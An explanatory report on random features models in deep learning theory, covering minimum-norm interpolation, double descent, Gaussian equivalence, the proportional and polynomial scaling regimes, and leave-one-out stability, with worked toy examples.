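# Random features models as a tool for studying the stability, privacy and robustness of deep learning

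## What is a random features model, and why use one to study neural networks?

A random features model is a small neural network in which training changes only the last layer. A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, arranged in layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and then applies a simple nonlinear function to every entry of the result. Training normally adjusts the weights of all the layers until the network's outputs match the labels of a set of training examples. In a random features model, the first layer's weights are set at random and then kept fixed. Training adjusts only the second layer's weights, which combine the first layer's outputs into a prediction. The training problem then has a closed-form solution, and theorists use the model to work out on paper what very large networks may do.

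In symbols the model is

f(x) = φ(Vx)·θ.

The input x is a list of d numbers, such as the brightness of d pixels. V is a random matrix with p rows and d columns. The activation function φ acts on each entry of Vx separately. A common choice is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. The p numbers in φ(Vx) are the features of x, and θ holds the p weights learned in training. In *Beyond the Universal Law of Robustness*, Bombari, Kiyani and Mondelli (2023) draw the entries of V from a Gaussian distribution with variance 1/d and use inputs of Euclidean length √d, so the entries of Vx have a typical size of about one however large d is.

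A random features problem has three sizes: the input dimension d, the number of training examples n, and the number of trainable parameters p, which is also the width of the network. A model is overparameterized when p is larger than n, and most puzzles about deep learning concern this case. Throughout the subject, researchers study how some property of the model changes as p grows.

### Training is linear regression

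Training with squared loss means choosing θ to make ‖Φθ − y‖² small, where row i of Φ holds the p features of training example i and y lists the n labels. Since V never changes, Φ is a table of known numbers and the predictions Φθ are linear in θ. *To Grok Grokking*, a 2026 paper on delayed generalization, therefore treats the random-features network as a special case of linear regression. The model can still be nonlinear in the input x, as far as φ and V allow.

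With p larger than n there are more unknowns than equations, and in general infinitely many choices of θ fit every training label exactly. Fitting every label exactly is interpolation. A case small enough to do by hand has d = 2, n = 2 and p = 3, with the ReLU as activation. Suppose the random draw, rounded to whole numbers, gave V the rows (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The first training input is (1, 0) with label 3, and the second is (0, 1) with label 0. Multiplying by V and applying the ReLU gives the features (1, 0, 1) for the first example and (0, 1, 1) for the second. A perfect fit therefore requires

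θ₁ + θ₃ = 3 and θ₂ + θ₃ = 0.

Every θ of the form (3 − t, −t, t) satisfies both equations, whatever the number t. The fits agree on the training data and disagree elsewhere. The new input (1, −1) has features (1, 0, 0), so the prediction there is simply θ₁:

| θ | Output at (1, 0) | Output at (0, 1) | Output at the new input (1, −1) | Squared length of θ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0, 0) | 3 | 0 | 3 | 9 |
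| (2, −1, 1) | 3 | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| (0, −3, 3) | 3 | 0 | 0 | 18 |

Every row in the table fits the training labels, so which one we get depends on the training algorithm. The standard algorithm, gradient descent, repeatedly moves θ a little in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. That direction is a combination of the training examples' feature vectors, each weighted by the current error on its example. Suppose θ starts at 0 and each step adds half of that combination. The errors are 3 and 0, so the first step adds 1.5 times (1, 0, 1), and θ becomes (1.5, 0, 1.5). The model now fits the first label, but its second output is 1.5 too high, so the second step subtracts 0.75 times (0, 1, 1), leaving (1.5, −0.75, 0.75). After four steps θ is (1.875, −0.9375, 0.9375), and the sequence converges to (2, −1, 1), the fit with the smallest squared length in the table.

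That is no accident of the numbers. Because each step adds only multiples of the training feature vectors, θ always has the form Φᵀc for some list c of n coefficients. (In the toy case this means that the third entry always equals the sum of the first two, and only t = 1 satisfies that.) Exact fit then requires ΦΦᵀc = y, and if the n × n matrix ΦΦᵀ is invertible there is a single solution:

θ̂ = Φᵀ(ΦΦᵀ)⁻¹y.

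Any other exact fit equals θ̂ plus a vector orthogonal to every training feature vector, so by Pythagoras' theorem it is longer than θ̂. This makes θ̂ the minimum-norm interpolator. *Deep learning: a statistical viewpoint* (Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin, 2021) presents this as perhaps the simplest example of implicit regularization. The loss has no penalty on the length of θ, so the preference for a short θ comes from the algorithm alone. If gradient descent starts at some nonzero θ₀, it instead ends at the exact fit closest to θ₀, as Bombari and colleagues note.

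An engineer can also ask for a short θ openly. A ridge penalty adds λ‖θ‖² to the loss, where λ is a positive number, and the solution becomes

θ̂(λ) = Φᵀ(ΦΦᵀ + λI)⁻¹y,

with I the identity matrix. In the toy case λ = 1 gives θ = (1.125, −0.375, 0.75). This vector is much shorter, with a squared length of about 2, and it no longer fits: the outputs on the two training examples are 1.875 and 0.375 instead of 3 and 0. With λ = 0.1 they are about 2.82 and 0.09, and as λ shrinks to zero the solution returns to the minimum-norm interpolator. The penalty trades accuracy on the training labels for smaller weights, which pays off when the labels contain noise that is not worth fitting. It also tells us something about training without any penalty. Bartlett and colleagues report that stopping gradient descent early, when its steps are tiny, gives nearly the same test error as some value of λ, so a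 theorem about ridge regression is roughly a theorem about early stopping too.

### A shortcut for kernel methods

The idea of leaving some weights random is as old as neural networks. *Additive function approximation in the brain* (2019) traces it from Frank Rosenblatt's 1958 perceptron, an early model of the retina, to later versions such as functional link networks and extreme learning machines. The version that theorists now study comes from *Random Features for Large-Scale Kernel Machines* (2007), in which Rahimi and Recht aimed to reduce the computation required by kernel machines, a different kind of model, rather than to explain neural networks.

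A kernel method predicts the label of a new input as a weighted sum of its similarities to the training inputs, measured by a fixed function k(x, x′) called the kernel. Kernel methods are flexible but slow, because training on n inputs uses an n × n table of similarities and each prediction may need much of the training set. In 2007, training on half a million examples could take days on a powerful workstation. Rahimi and Recht approximated the kernel with an average over random features. For the popular Gaussian kernel, which falls off with the squared distance between two inputs, they drew random directions from a Gaussian distribution, projected each input onto them, and took sines and cosines of the results to get the features. The average product of corresponding features of x and x′ equals k(x, x′) up to a random error that shrinks as the number of features grows. Ridge regression on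 these features then gives nearly the same predictions as the kernel method.

On a forest-cover classification task with 522,000 examples, an exact kernel machine took 44 hours and got 2.2% of the test cases wrong, while ridge regression on random features reached the same error rate in 25 minutes. Those features came from a second method, which divides the input space into random grids. Random sines and cosines did much worse on this task, with 11.6% errors, but on a census-based task with 32,000 examples they matched the exact method's accuracy in 9 seconds instead of 7 minutes. So the approximation works, but the choice of features matters, and a lucky random draw can't make up for features that suit the task poorly.

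A year later, Rahimi and Recht (2008) no longer started from a kernel. In *Weighted Sums of Random Kitchen Sinks*, they analysed "shallow random networks", which are weighted sums of arbitrary random nonlinear functions of the input, and bounded their test error in terms of the number of examples and the number of functions.

Random features approach a kernel method as p grows, so a kernel method is a random features network of infinite width. Work in the 1990s had already connected very wide networks with random weights to kernels. The connection drew more attention when experiments showed that deep networks with far more parameters than examples could fit even random labels exactly, while the same architectures still predicted well on real data. Classical statistics would lead us to expect such models to predict poorly. *The generalization error of random features regression* (Mei and Montanari,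 2020) showed that the random features model reproduces this behavior, including a test error that falls again once p is well past n, and that one can calculate the whole test error curve exactly when d, n and p are large.

### Why plain linear regression will not do

When the training is linear regression, a simpler model drops the random layer and regresses the labels directly on x. Researchers have used this model with some success. *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (Hastie, Montanari and colleagues, 2019) studies minimum-norm least squares in detail and cites several authors who argued that it captures the basic behaviour of deep networks, at least early in training, when the weights have barely moved.

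A linear model on the raw input has one parameter per input coordinate, so p = d. Giving a model of 1,000-pixel images more parameters therefore requires images with more pixels, which changes the data along with the model. Such an experiment cannot separate the effect of the extra parameters from that of the extra dimensions. In a random features model, the width sets the number of parameters, so p can run from ten to ten million while d and n stay fixed. This is the decisive reason to use one for questions about parameter count, and it comes up in each line of work. *The curse of overparametrization in adversarial training* (Hassani and Javanmard, 2022) gives this reason in its study of attacks on a model's inputs, and *Privacy for Free in the Overparameterized Regime* (Bombari and Mondelli, 2025) rules out linear regression on the same grounds when studying how privacy affects a large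 model's performance.

Mei and Montanari list further defects of linear models. In the standard linear model with Gaussian data, test error is lowest with fewer parameters than examples, unless the theorist builds in a special mismatch between the model and the truth. Some ridge penalty always gives lower test error than none, which does not fit the good results that practitioners get from networks that interpolate. A linear model is also linear in x, unlike real networks. Kernel regression avoids most of these defects, but its main defect is that its width is already infinite and so cannot be varied. That leaves random features as about the simplest choice, and researchers still use them. Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks*, pick random features and kernel regression as the simplest overparameterized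 models that still allow exact analysis.

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, compare such solvable models to the harmonic oscillator and the hydrogen atom in physics. Few real systems are harmonic oscillators, but physicists learn from studying them what to look for in other systems. The comparison fairly describes the purpose of studying random features models. Whether it holds depends on how much a network relies on adapting its first layers during training, since a random features model keeps those layers fixed. The evidence on this comes later in the report.

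### The neighbouring model: neural tangent kernel regression

Much of this literature also uses a second simplified model, neural tangent kernel (NTK) regression. It replaces a network with its first-order Taylor expansion in the weights around their random starting values, which is the starting output plus the gradient times the change in the weights. The result is again linear in what training adjusts, so squared loss again gives linear regression, this time with the gradient at the starting point as the feature vector. The kernel is the dot product of two such gradients. NTK regression describes real training well when the weights barely move, as happens in extremely wide networks with a certain scaling of the starting weights, and Simon and colleagues cite evidence that fine-tuning language models comes close to it. In a two-layer network, random features regression trains only the second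 layer, while NTK regression, in the form that Bartlett and colleagues compare with it, trains only small changes to the first. The first layer has one weight for each pair of neuron and input coordinate, so p equals the width in the random features model and the width times d in the NTK model. With a width of 500 and inputs with 1,000 coordinates, the random features model has 500 trainable parameters and the NTK model has 500,000, which is why the two can behave differently at the same width.

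### What researchers probe with it

Theorists first worked out the random features model's test error. The other properties studied, such as stability, privacy and robustness, concern what can go wrong even when a model predicts well on average.

A single training example can influence a model's predictions. Suppose a bank trains a credit-scoring model on past customers, then deletes one customer's record and trains again. If another applicant's score changes sharply, the model depended heavily on that record. A related problem is that models can leak their training data. If a hospital publishes a model trained on patients' files, an outsider who can only query the model may still work out a patient's diagnosis, or merely that the patient was in the files. Bombari and Mondelli start from attacks of this kind, which have recovered information about the training sets of deep networks.

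An attacker with no interest in the training data can instead make small changes to the input. For example, altering every pixel of a cat photograph by an amount too small to see can change the model's answer to "dog". The attacker must choose the change carefully, since random noise of the same size usually does little harm. Errors can also increase without an attacker when the data shift. For example, the error rate of a model trained on X-rays from one hospital's scanner can rise when the model is used at another hospital with a newer scanner and older patients.

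The last property is copying training samples, which matters most for models that generate images or text. For example, a user might ask an image generator for a new portrait and get back a photograph of a real person from the training set. People often call this memorization, but they also use that word for fitting random labels and for depending on a single example, and a model can do one of these without the others. Storing data is sometimes desirable, however. Farné and colleagues point out that a language model should learn the rule that turns "jump" into "jumped" and also store the exception that turns "go" into "went".

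## How can the model be solved exactly when everything is large?

The formula θ̂ = Φᵀ(ΦΦᵀ)⁻¹y gives the trained weights for a particular V and training set. It does not show how the test error depends on p, because Φ is an n × p matrix of random numbers that have passed through the function φ. But the test error averages over all these entries, so when there are very many of them it hardly varies from one random draw to the next. Theorists therefore let d, n and p grow to infinity and calculate the value that the test error approaches.

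The simplest approach is the proportional limit, in which d, n and p grow while the ratios p/d and n/d stay fixed. With n/d = 3 and p/d = 6, for example, the sizes (d, n, p) could be (100, 300, 600), then (1,000, 3,000, 6,000), and so on. The limit is useful in practice because its predictions are accurate even at fairly small sizes. In simulations by Mei and Montanari with d = 100 and n = 300, the measured test errors lie on the theoretical curve.

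### Splitting the activation into a line and a remainder

The nonlinear function φ is the main obstacle, and the standard way around it is to expand φ in Hermite polynomials. The first three are He₀(z) = 1, He₁(z) = z and He₂(z) = (z² − 1)/√2. If G is a standard Gaussian variable, the average of He_j(G)·He_k(G) is 0 when j and k differ and 1 when they are equal. Nearly any activation can then take the form

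φ(z) = μ0 + μ1·z + μ2·He₂(z) + μ3·He₃(z) + ...,

where the Hermite coefficient μk is the average of φ(G)·He_k(G). The squares of the coefficients add up to the average of φ(G)². It is convenient to lump together everything from the quadratic term onwards and to write μ*² = μ2² + μ3² + ... for its total weight.

The ReLU sets negative values of G to zero, so the average of φ(G)² is half the average of G², or 0.5. The constant coefficient is μ0 = 1/√(2π), so μ0² ≈ 0.159. The linear coefficient is μ1 = 1/2, so μ1² = 0.25. The remainder is μ*² = 0.5 − 0.159 − 0.25 ≈ 0.091, of which the quadratic term contributes about 0.080. The constant and linear terms therefore account for a little over four fifths of the ReLU's output, measured by its average square.

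The remainder is a deterministic function of z. Since the ReLU of z equals z/2 + |z|/2, subtracting the constant and the linear part leaves |z|/2 − 0.399. At z = 1, the ReLU's output of 1 is the sum of the constant 0.399, the linear part 0.5 and the remainder 0.101. The central idea is that in high dimensions this remainder can be treated as noise.

To see why, take two neurons, corresponding to two rows of V. Two random directions in d dimensions are almost perpendicular, so the correlation ρ between the neurons' inputs is about 1/√d. The linear parts of their outputs have correlation ρ, the quadratic parts have correlation ρ², and higher-order parts have even smaller correlations. With d = 10,000, ρ is about 0.01 and ρ² about 0.0001. The remainders of different neurons are therefore nearly uncorrelated with each other, and they are uncorrelated with the input x.

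Tiny correlations can add up across many neurons. The largest eigenvalue of the correlation matrix measures their combined effect, and for a p × p matrix of random entries of size 1/d it is about √p/d. (The entries also share a small positive average, which only adds to the constant part μ0.) If p is proportional to d, √p/d goes to zero and we can ignore the correlations. If p grows like d², it does not go to zero. The linear parts have correlations of size 1/√d and a combined effect of about √(p/d), which does not vanish in the proportional limit, so we have to keep them.

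This suggests replacing the features by simpler ones:

φ(Vx) → μ0 + μ1·Vx + μ*·w,

where w is a vector of p independent standard Gaussian variables, drawn afresh for each input. Gaussian equivalence is the statement that this replacement leaves the training and test error unchanged in the limit. It concerns those averages, and it does not imply that the two models give the same answer on a particular input. *On double-descent in uncertainty quantification in overparametrized models* (2022) traces the idea to a 2010 result on the eigenvalues of kernel matrices.

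### The test error and its peak

The equivalent problem is easiest when p is far larger than d and n. The random parts of the features then average out, and the table of similarities between training examples, ΦΦᵀ/p, approaches

μ1²·XXᵀ/d + μ*²·I,

plus a constant from μ0, where row i of X is training input i. The term μ*²·I sits exactly where a ridge penalty would put λI. A very wide random features model trained without any penalty thus behaves like ridge regression on the raw inputs, with a penalty of (μ*²/μ1²)·d. For the ReLU this is about 0.36·d. Mei and Montanari call the effect self-induced regularization.

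When p is comparable to n, the random parts do not average out, and the calculation needs heavier tools. Mei and Montanari carried it out for inputs and rows of V spread uniformly over spheres. The target function has a linear part, whose coefficient vector has squared length F1², and a nonlinear part of variance F*², which they take to be random. The labels also contain noise of variance τ². Their theorem gives the limit of the test error as

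F1²·B + (F*² + τ²)·V_err + F*².

The bias B and the variance V_err depend only on p/d, n/d, μ1/μ* and λ/μ*², so two activations with the same ratio μ1/μ* produce the same curves once λ is rescaled. A computer finds B and V_err in general by solving two coupled equations. When λ goes to zero there are explicit formulas. (The theorem holds for a positive λ, which then goes to zero after the sizes have gone to infinity. Mei and Montanari conjecture, but do not prove, that this is also the error of the minimum-norm interpolator.)

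For the ReLU with n = 3d, a linear target with F1² = 1, label noise τ² = 0.5 and vanishing λ, these formulas give:

| p/n | Error without label noise | Added by label noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.78 | 0.13 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.50 | 1.12 |
| 0.9 | 1.63 | 4.50 | 6.13 |
| 1 | infinite | infinite | infinite |
| 1.1 | 1.48 | 5.16 | 6.64 |
| 2 | 0.17 | 0.66 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 0.04 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
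| very large | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.19 |

A model that always outputs zero would have an error of 1. As p grows, the total error first dips below 1, then rises to infinity at p = n, where the model can first fit every label, and keeps falling after that. This pattern is called double descent. The widest model in the table has the lowest error.

The peak comes from the smallest eigenvalue of the feature kernel ΦΦᵀ. The minimum-norm interpolator has squared length yᵀ(ΦΦᵀ)⁻¹y, to which a label component c along an eigenvector with eigenvalue s contributes c²/s. When s is tiny, the corresponding combination of the training examples' feature vectors nearly cancels, so the model needs very large weights to fit the labels along that eigenvector.

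Two training examples are enough to show the effect. Suppose the features of the first are (1, 1) with label 0, and those of the second are (1, 1.1) with label 1. The only exact fit is θ = (−10, 10), with a squared length of 200. Adding a random feature that happens to be 1 for the first example and −1 for the second makes the examples much less similar. The minimum-norm fit is then about (0.23, 0.26, −0.49), with a squared length of 0.36.

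Widening a large model has the same effect, but more smoothly. If the features were only the noise part μ*·w, random matrix theory would put the smallest eigenvalue of ΦΦᵀ near μ*²(√p − √n)². With n = 10,000 and the ReLU's μ*², this is about 9 at p = 12,100 and about 900 at p = 40,000, while at p = n the smallest eigenvalue is around 0.00001. Below the peak, where p < n, the same argument applies to the p × p matrix ΦᵀΦ. *Asymptotics of Random Feature Regression Beyond the Linear Scaling Regime* (Hu, Lu and Misiakiewicz, 2024) gives the same explanation in terms of the condition number of Φ, the ratio of its largest to its smallest singular value, which diverges as Φ becomes square.

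In plain linear regression only the variance has a peak, because without label noise the large weights have nothing to amplify. In the random features model the error diverges even without label noise, because in the equivalent model the features contain the noise w. No combination of p such features reproduces a linear target perfectly, and the part they miss acts like label noise.

A ridge penalty adds λ to every eigenvalue, which keeps the smallest one away from zero. Mei and Montanari find that with the best λ for each width, the peak disappears and the test error falls steadily as p grows. For very wide models, however, they prove that any penalty increases the error when the signal-to-noise ratio, F1²/(F*² + τ²), exceeds a critical value. For the ReLU, their formula gives a critical value of μ1²/μ*², or about 2.75, for any n/d. Self-induced regularization explains this value. For ridge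 regression on raw inputs with this kind of data, the best penalty is d divided by the signal-to-noise ratio. The wide ReLU model has a built-in penalty of 0.36·d, which is already too large if the ratio exceeds 1/0.36, and a positive λ can only increase it.

The peak's location depends on the loss. *A Precise Performance Analysis of Learning with Random Features* (2020) covers general convex losses and places the peak at p/n = 1 for linear regression but near 0.4 for binary classification. In both cases the peak is where the training error reaches zero. Classification gets there with fewer features because each example only has to fall on the right side of a boundary, while regression has to match n numbers exactly.

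### The proof tools

The test error of ridge regression depends on the resolvent, the inverse matrix (ΦᵀΦ + λI)⁻¹. A leave-one-out argument from random matrix theory, the study of the eigenvalues of large random matrices, gives the average of the resolvent's diagonal entries. Removing one example or one feature hardly changes this average, so the values before and after removal must agree in the limit. Setting them equal gives an equation for the average.

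The test error also contains products of several random matrices, which a single resolvent does not capture. A linear pencil handles these products by arranging the separate matrices as blocks of one larger matrix. Mei and Montanari build a matrix with p + n rows whose blocks contain five adjustable coefficients. They compute its log-determinant and differentiate it with respect to the coefficients to get the terms of the test error.

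In *Characterizing the Generalization Error of Random Feature Regression with Arbitrary Data-Augmentation*, Morisset, Durmus and Hardy (2026) extend these arguments to training with altered copies of the examples, such as noisy or partly masked ones. This is harder because a copy is not independent of its original. They find that augmentation can greatly reduce the variance over a wide range of λ, and that the bias need not rise steadily in exchange.

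The convex Gaussian min-max theorem can be used when the loss gives no formula for θ̂, as with the logistic loss used in classification. It applies to problems that minimize over one set of variables and maximize over another, with a Gaussian random matrix coupling the two. It replaces the matrix with two random vectors without changing the optimal value in the limit, which reduces the problem to an optimization over a few numbers. *Precise Statistical Analysis of Classification Accuracies for Adversarial Training* (Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi, 2022) uses the theorem to predict the accuracy of linear classifiers. The theorem needs Gaussian data, so for random features one must first prove Gaussian equivalence. Hassani and Javanmard prove a version of this equivalence for adversarial training.

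The replica method, which comes from statistical physics, calculates the average of a logarithm. This is hard to do directly, so the method averages the k-th power instead, as if k copies of the model shared one training set, and then lets k shrink to zero. The last step isn't guaranteed to be valid, so the results need separate confirmation, which they often get. For example, Hu and Lu (2020) report in *Universality Laws for High-Dimensional Learning with Random Features* that the replica formulas for random features with general convex losses were later proved rigorously.

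### What the proportional limit hides

In the proportional limit, the random features model learns only the linear part of the target. The test error therefore includes F*², the variance of the nonlinear part, for every choice of p/d and n/d. The nonlinear part also acts as extra label noise during training, adding to the noise variance τ². Mei and Montanari illustrate this with a linear target x₁ with label noise of variance 0.5 and two noiseless targets that add a quadratic term of the same variance to x₁. The test error curves for the three tasks nearly coincide.

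When n grows only in proportion to d, even a very wide nonlinear model can learn only a linear function, because there are too few examples to learn more. A linear function of d = 1,000 variables has about 1,000 coefficients. A general quadratic function has about 500,000 more, and 3,000 examples cannot determine them. To learn more than a linear function, n and p must both grow faster than d, which is the polynomial regime.

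The test error falls in steps as n and p grow. Mei, Misiakiewicz and Montanari calculated it when n and p grow like different, non-integer powers of d. Hu and colleagues added the integer powers, where the steps occur, and the case where n and p grow at the same rate. If d^l ≪ n ≪ d^(l+1) and p is much larger than n, the model learns only the best degree-l polynomial approximation to the target, so the test error barely changes as n grows within this range. With d = 1,000, for example, going from 10,000 to 100,000 examples brings almost no improvement, because the model has already learned the linear part of the target and cannot yet learn the quadratic part.

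The number of features limits the model in the same way. Hu and colleagues summarize this in a rule of thumb:

R(n, p) ≈ max{R(n, ∞), R(∞, p)},

where R(n, p) is the test error with n examples and p features. The first term is the error of the kernel method, which has infinitely many features, and the second is the error that p features would leave after training on unlimited data. With d = 1,000, n = 30 million and p = 30,000, the examples would suffice for a quadratic function but the features do not, so the model fits a line. With p = 1 billion it fits the quadratic part as well. The rule breaks down when p is close to n, where the peak appears.

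| Sizes | Example with d = 1,000 | What the model fits | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| n and p proportional to d | n = 3,000, p = 6,000 | some of the linear part | exact curve, peak at p = n |
| d ≪ n ≪ d², p ≫ n | n = 30,000, p = 100 million | the whole linear part | plateau |
| n and p proportional to d² | n = 3 million, p = 6 million | the linear part and some of the quadratic part | exact curve, peak at p = n |
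| d² ≪ n ≪ d³, p ≫ n | n = 30 million, p = 1 billion | everything up to degree 2 | lower plateau |
| d ≪ p ≪ d², n ≫ p | n = 30 million, p = 30,000 | the whole linear part | plateau that more data do not lower |

When n and p are both proportional to d^l, the error follows the formula of the proportional limit, with rescaled sizes and applied to the degree-l part of the target. Hu and colleagues tested this with d = 100 and n = 12,500. The test error and the length of θ̂ both peaked at p = n. Beyond the peak, the training error was around one millionth and the test error fell towards that of the kernel method. Raising p to a higher power of d does not reduce the test error further, so there is little reason to make p larger than a big multiple of n. Width usually helps, but they also found that if λ is too small and the noise is large, the best model can have far fewer features than examples.

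The plateaus also matter for other properties. Bombari and Mondelli study privacy on the first plateau, with n between d and d^(3/2), where the examples beyond those needed to learn the task can offset the accuracy lost by training privately.

The proportional limit also excludes widths p much larger than d·n. Because n is proportional to d, d·n grows like d², while p grows only like d, so p/(d·n) goes to zero however large we make the fixed ratio p/d. Letting p/d go to infinity afterwards does not help because, as Mei and Montanari point out, that describes a width larger than any constant times d, which can still be far smaller than d·n. The difference is harmless for test error, but it matters when we ask whether a model can fit all its labels and still react only mildly to small changes in its input. A lower bound that Hassani and Javanmard cite puts the number of parameters this takes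 at about d·n.

### Where Gaussian equivalence holds and where it fails

For squared loss with a ridge penalty, Mei and Montanari proved Gaussian equivalence in the proportional limit, and Hu and colleagues proved it in the polynomial regime. Both results are for targets whose nonlinear or highest-degree parts are random.

Other losses are harder because θ̂ has no explicit formula to compare between the two models. Hu and Lu proved the equivalence in the proportional limit for smooth convex losses with a strongly convex penalty. They start from the real features and replace the training examples by their Gaussian counterparts one at a time. There are n replacements, so each must change the result by much less than 1/n. To show this, they compare the model with one trained without the example being replaced. That model's weights are independent of the example, and its output on that example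 is a sum of p small, weakly dependent terms, which is close to Gaussian by a version of the central limit theorem. Their proof requires Gaussian inputs and an odd activation, which excludes the ReLU. In their ReLU simulations with d = 200 and n = 600, however, the two models' errors were already very close.

*Deterministic equivalent and error universality of deep random features learning* (2023) and *Precise Asymptotic Analysis of Deep Random Feature Models* (2023) extend the result to networks with several frozen random layers followed by a trained last layer. The argument above no longer applies if training also changes V, because it relies on the rows of V being independent of the data.

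The Gaussian model can fail when n and p are proportional to d². Wen, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *When does Gaussian equivalence fail and how to fix it*, compared two targets for which the Gaussian model predicts the same errors. One depends on x only through its projection u·x onto a single direction u. The other spreads random coefficients over all quadratic and cubic polynomials. They used ReLU features with d = 50 and n = 1,250. With quadratic training and test losses, the Gaussian prediction was right for both targets. When they trained with the hinge loss (another loss for classification) or measured the rate of wrong answers, the prediction was still right for the spread-out target but wrong for the single-direction target.

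The reason is the distribution of the model's output on new inputs. With the spread-out target, the output is a sum of very many small terms and is approximately Gaussian. With the single direction, part of the output is a multiple of G² − 1, where G = u·x, which is lopsided because it can be very large but never falls below a fixed value. The Gaussian model reproduces the means and covariances, which are all that squared loss depends on, but it does not reproduce the whole distribution, which the error rate depends on. This problem does not arise in the proportional limit, because the model cannot fit the quadratic part of the target there.

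Wen and colleagues correct the model by adding G² − 1 as one non-Gaussian component and keeping everything else Gaussian. They prove that the corrected model gives the right training and test errors for a broad class of losses when n and p are proportional to d². The correction can also change the results qualitatively. For example, in binary classification with a target that depends on a single direction, the true decision boundary consists of two parallel planes, which the purely Gaussian model does not reproduce.

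Unusual data can also break the equivalence. Wen and colleagues review work showing that when inputs come from a mixture of several clusters, replacing the mixture with a single Gaussian of the same covariance can give the wrong test error, for example when the clusters differ in spread. They also cite many numerical studies in which Gaussian models accurately predict errors for real data, and even for features taken from trained networks. The equivalent model is therefore a good default for mean squared error, but for error rates it needs checking whenever there are enough examples for the model to learn more than a linear function.

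## How much does one training example change the model?

Test error averages over the whole data distribution, so it reveals little about how far a trained model depends on one particular example. To find out, we can train the model twice, once on all n examples and once with the first example left out, and compare the outputs. Let z1 be the input of that example and y1 its label, and let f and f₋₁ be the models trained with and without it. The leave-one-out stability at an input z is

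S(z) = f(z) − f₋₁(z).

If S(z) is near zero, the model would have given almost the same answer without the example. The name "stability" is a little misleading, since a large S(z) means an unstable model. For models that interpolate, Bombari and Mondelli (2023) proved in *Stability, Generalization and Privacy* that the change at any other input equals the change at z1 multiplied by a factor that measures how similar the two inputs are.

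### The change at one input fixes the change everywhere

Let θ̂ and θ̂₋₁ be the minimum-norm interpolators with and without the example, and let δ be their difference θ̂ − θ̂₋₁. Both models fit the other n − 1 labels exactly, so δ is orthogonal to the feature vectors of those examples. Both are also combinations of training feature vectors, so δ is one as well. Only one direction satisfies both conditions. It is the direction of u, the part of φ(Vz1) that remains after we subtract its projection onto the span of the other examples' feature vectors. Hence δ = c·u for some number c, and

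S(z) = c·φ(Vz)·u and S(z1) = c·φ(Vz1)·u = c·‖u‖².

Dividing one equation by the other removes c:

S(z) = A(z, z1)·S(z1), where A(z, z1) = φ(Vz)·u / ‖u‖².

The factor A is the feature alignment between z and z1. It equals 1 when z is z1 and 0 when z is any other training input. The derivation assumes only that the training feature vectors are linearly independent, so it also applies to NTK regression and any other model with fixed features. A nonzero starting point θ₀ for gradient descent makes no difference, because it cancels in δ.

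The toy model with two training examples illustrates the identity. Its feature vectors are (1, 0, 1) with label 3 and (0, 1, 1) with label 0, and its minimum-norm interpolator is (2, −1, 1). Without the first example, z1, the shortest fit is θ = 0, so the output is 0 everywhere and S(z1) = 3. The projection of (1, 0, 1) onto (0, 1, 1) is (0, 0.5, 0.5), and subtracting it from (1, 0, 1) leaves u = (1, −0.5, 0.5), with squared length 1.5. The new input (1, −1) has features (1, 0, 0), whose dot product with u is 1, so its alignment with z1 is 1/1.5 = 2/3. The identity gives a change of 2/3 × 3 = 2, and the output there does change by 2, from 0 without z1 to 2 with it.

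The example labelled 0 also changes the model. If we leave it out instead, the model becomes (1.5, 0, 1.5), which outputs 1.5 on that example. Adding it back changes that output by −1.5. The example's alignment with the new input is −1/3, so the output at the new input rises by 0.5, from 1.5 to 2. An example's influence thus depends on how badly a model trained on the other examples predicts its label, not on the size of the label itself.

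### Stability at the example equals test error

An interpolating model outputs y1 at z1, so S(z1) = y1 − f₋₁(z1). This is the error that the model trained without the example makes on it. Since z1 had no part in training f₋₁, it serves as a test example, and averaging over the random draw of the data gives

average of S(z1)² = test error of f₋₁.

The test error here must include any label noise, because an interpolating model also fits the random part of y1, which a model trained on the other examples cannot predict.

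For the random features model, adding the label noise variance to the test error in the proportional limit gives the mean squared change. For the ReLU with n = 3d and noise variance 0.5, as in the earlier table, this change is about 7.1 at p = 1.1n, 1.3 at p = 2n, 0.8 at p = 10n and 0.7 for extremely wide models. A single example can thus change the model a lot near p = n. Widening the model reduces the change quickly at first and then hardly at all. The change never drops below the noise variance of 0.5, because the model still has to fit the noise.

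Rangamani, Rosasco and Poggio (2020), in *For interpolating kernel machines, minimizing the norm of the ERM solution*, reached a similar conclusion by comparing interpolating solutions. They measured how much the squared error on an example grows when training leaves it out, which for an interpolating model is S(z1)², and bounded the average of this quantity for every interpolating solution. The bound grows with the condition number of the kernel table ΦΦᵀ, which becomes very large near p = n, and it is smallest for the minimum-norm solution. Another interpolator could still be more stable on particular data, because they compared only the bounds. Their simulation of linear regression, with 1,000 dimensions and 200 examples, was consistent with this ranking. Every solution they tried fitted the training data perfectly, and the test error rose steadily with the distance from the minimum-norm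 solution.

A few examples can have much more influence than the average. *Influence Diagnostics in High-dimensional M-estimation* (Cui, 2026) derives the full distribution of influence for linear models with a ridge penalty, Gaussian inputs and n proportional to d. The influence of an example is the squared distance that the weights move when training leaves it out. With squared loss and Gaussian label noise, the influences are distributed like a squared Gaussian variable multiplied by a scale proportional to the test error. About half the examples then have less than half the average influence, and about one in twenty has at least 3.8 times the average. Lowering the test error reduces the largest influences in the same proportion as the typical ones. Cui also shows that with the logistic loss, used for classification, the most influential examples tend to lie close to the boundary between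 the two classes.

A ridge penalty weakens the influence of every example. Standard algebra for adding one example to a ridge regression gives S(z1) = h/(1 + h)·(y1 − f₋₁(z1)), where the positive number h shrinks as λ grows. Because h/(1 + h) is less than 1, the prediction moves only part of the way towards the new label. In the toy case with λ = 1, h is 5/3, so the prediction moves 5/8 of the way from 0 to 3, giving the output of 1.875 found earlier.

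### Querying the model with the irrelevant part of an example

A classifier should learn only from the part of an input that determines the label, but it may also learn from the rest. *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks* (Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri, 2022) describes a face classifier whose training set contained a picture of Tony Blair against a pink background. The trained model assigned a higher likelihood of "Tony Blair" to every image with a pink background.

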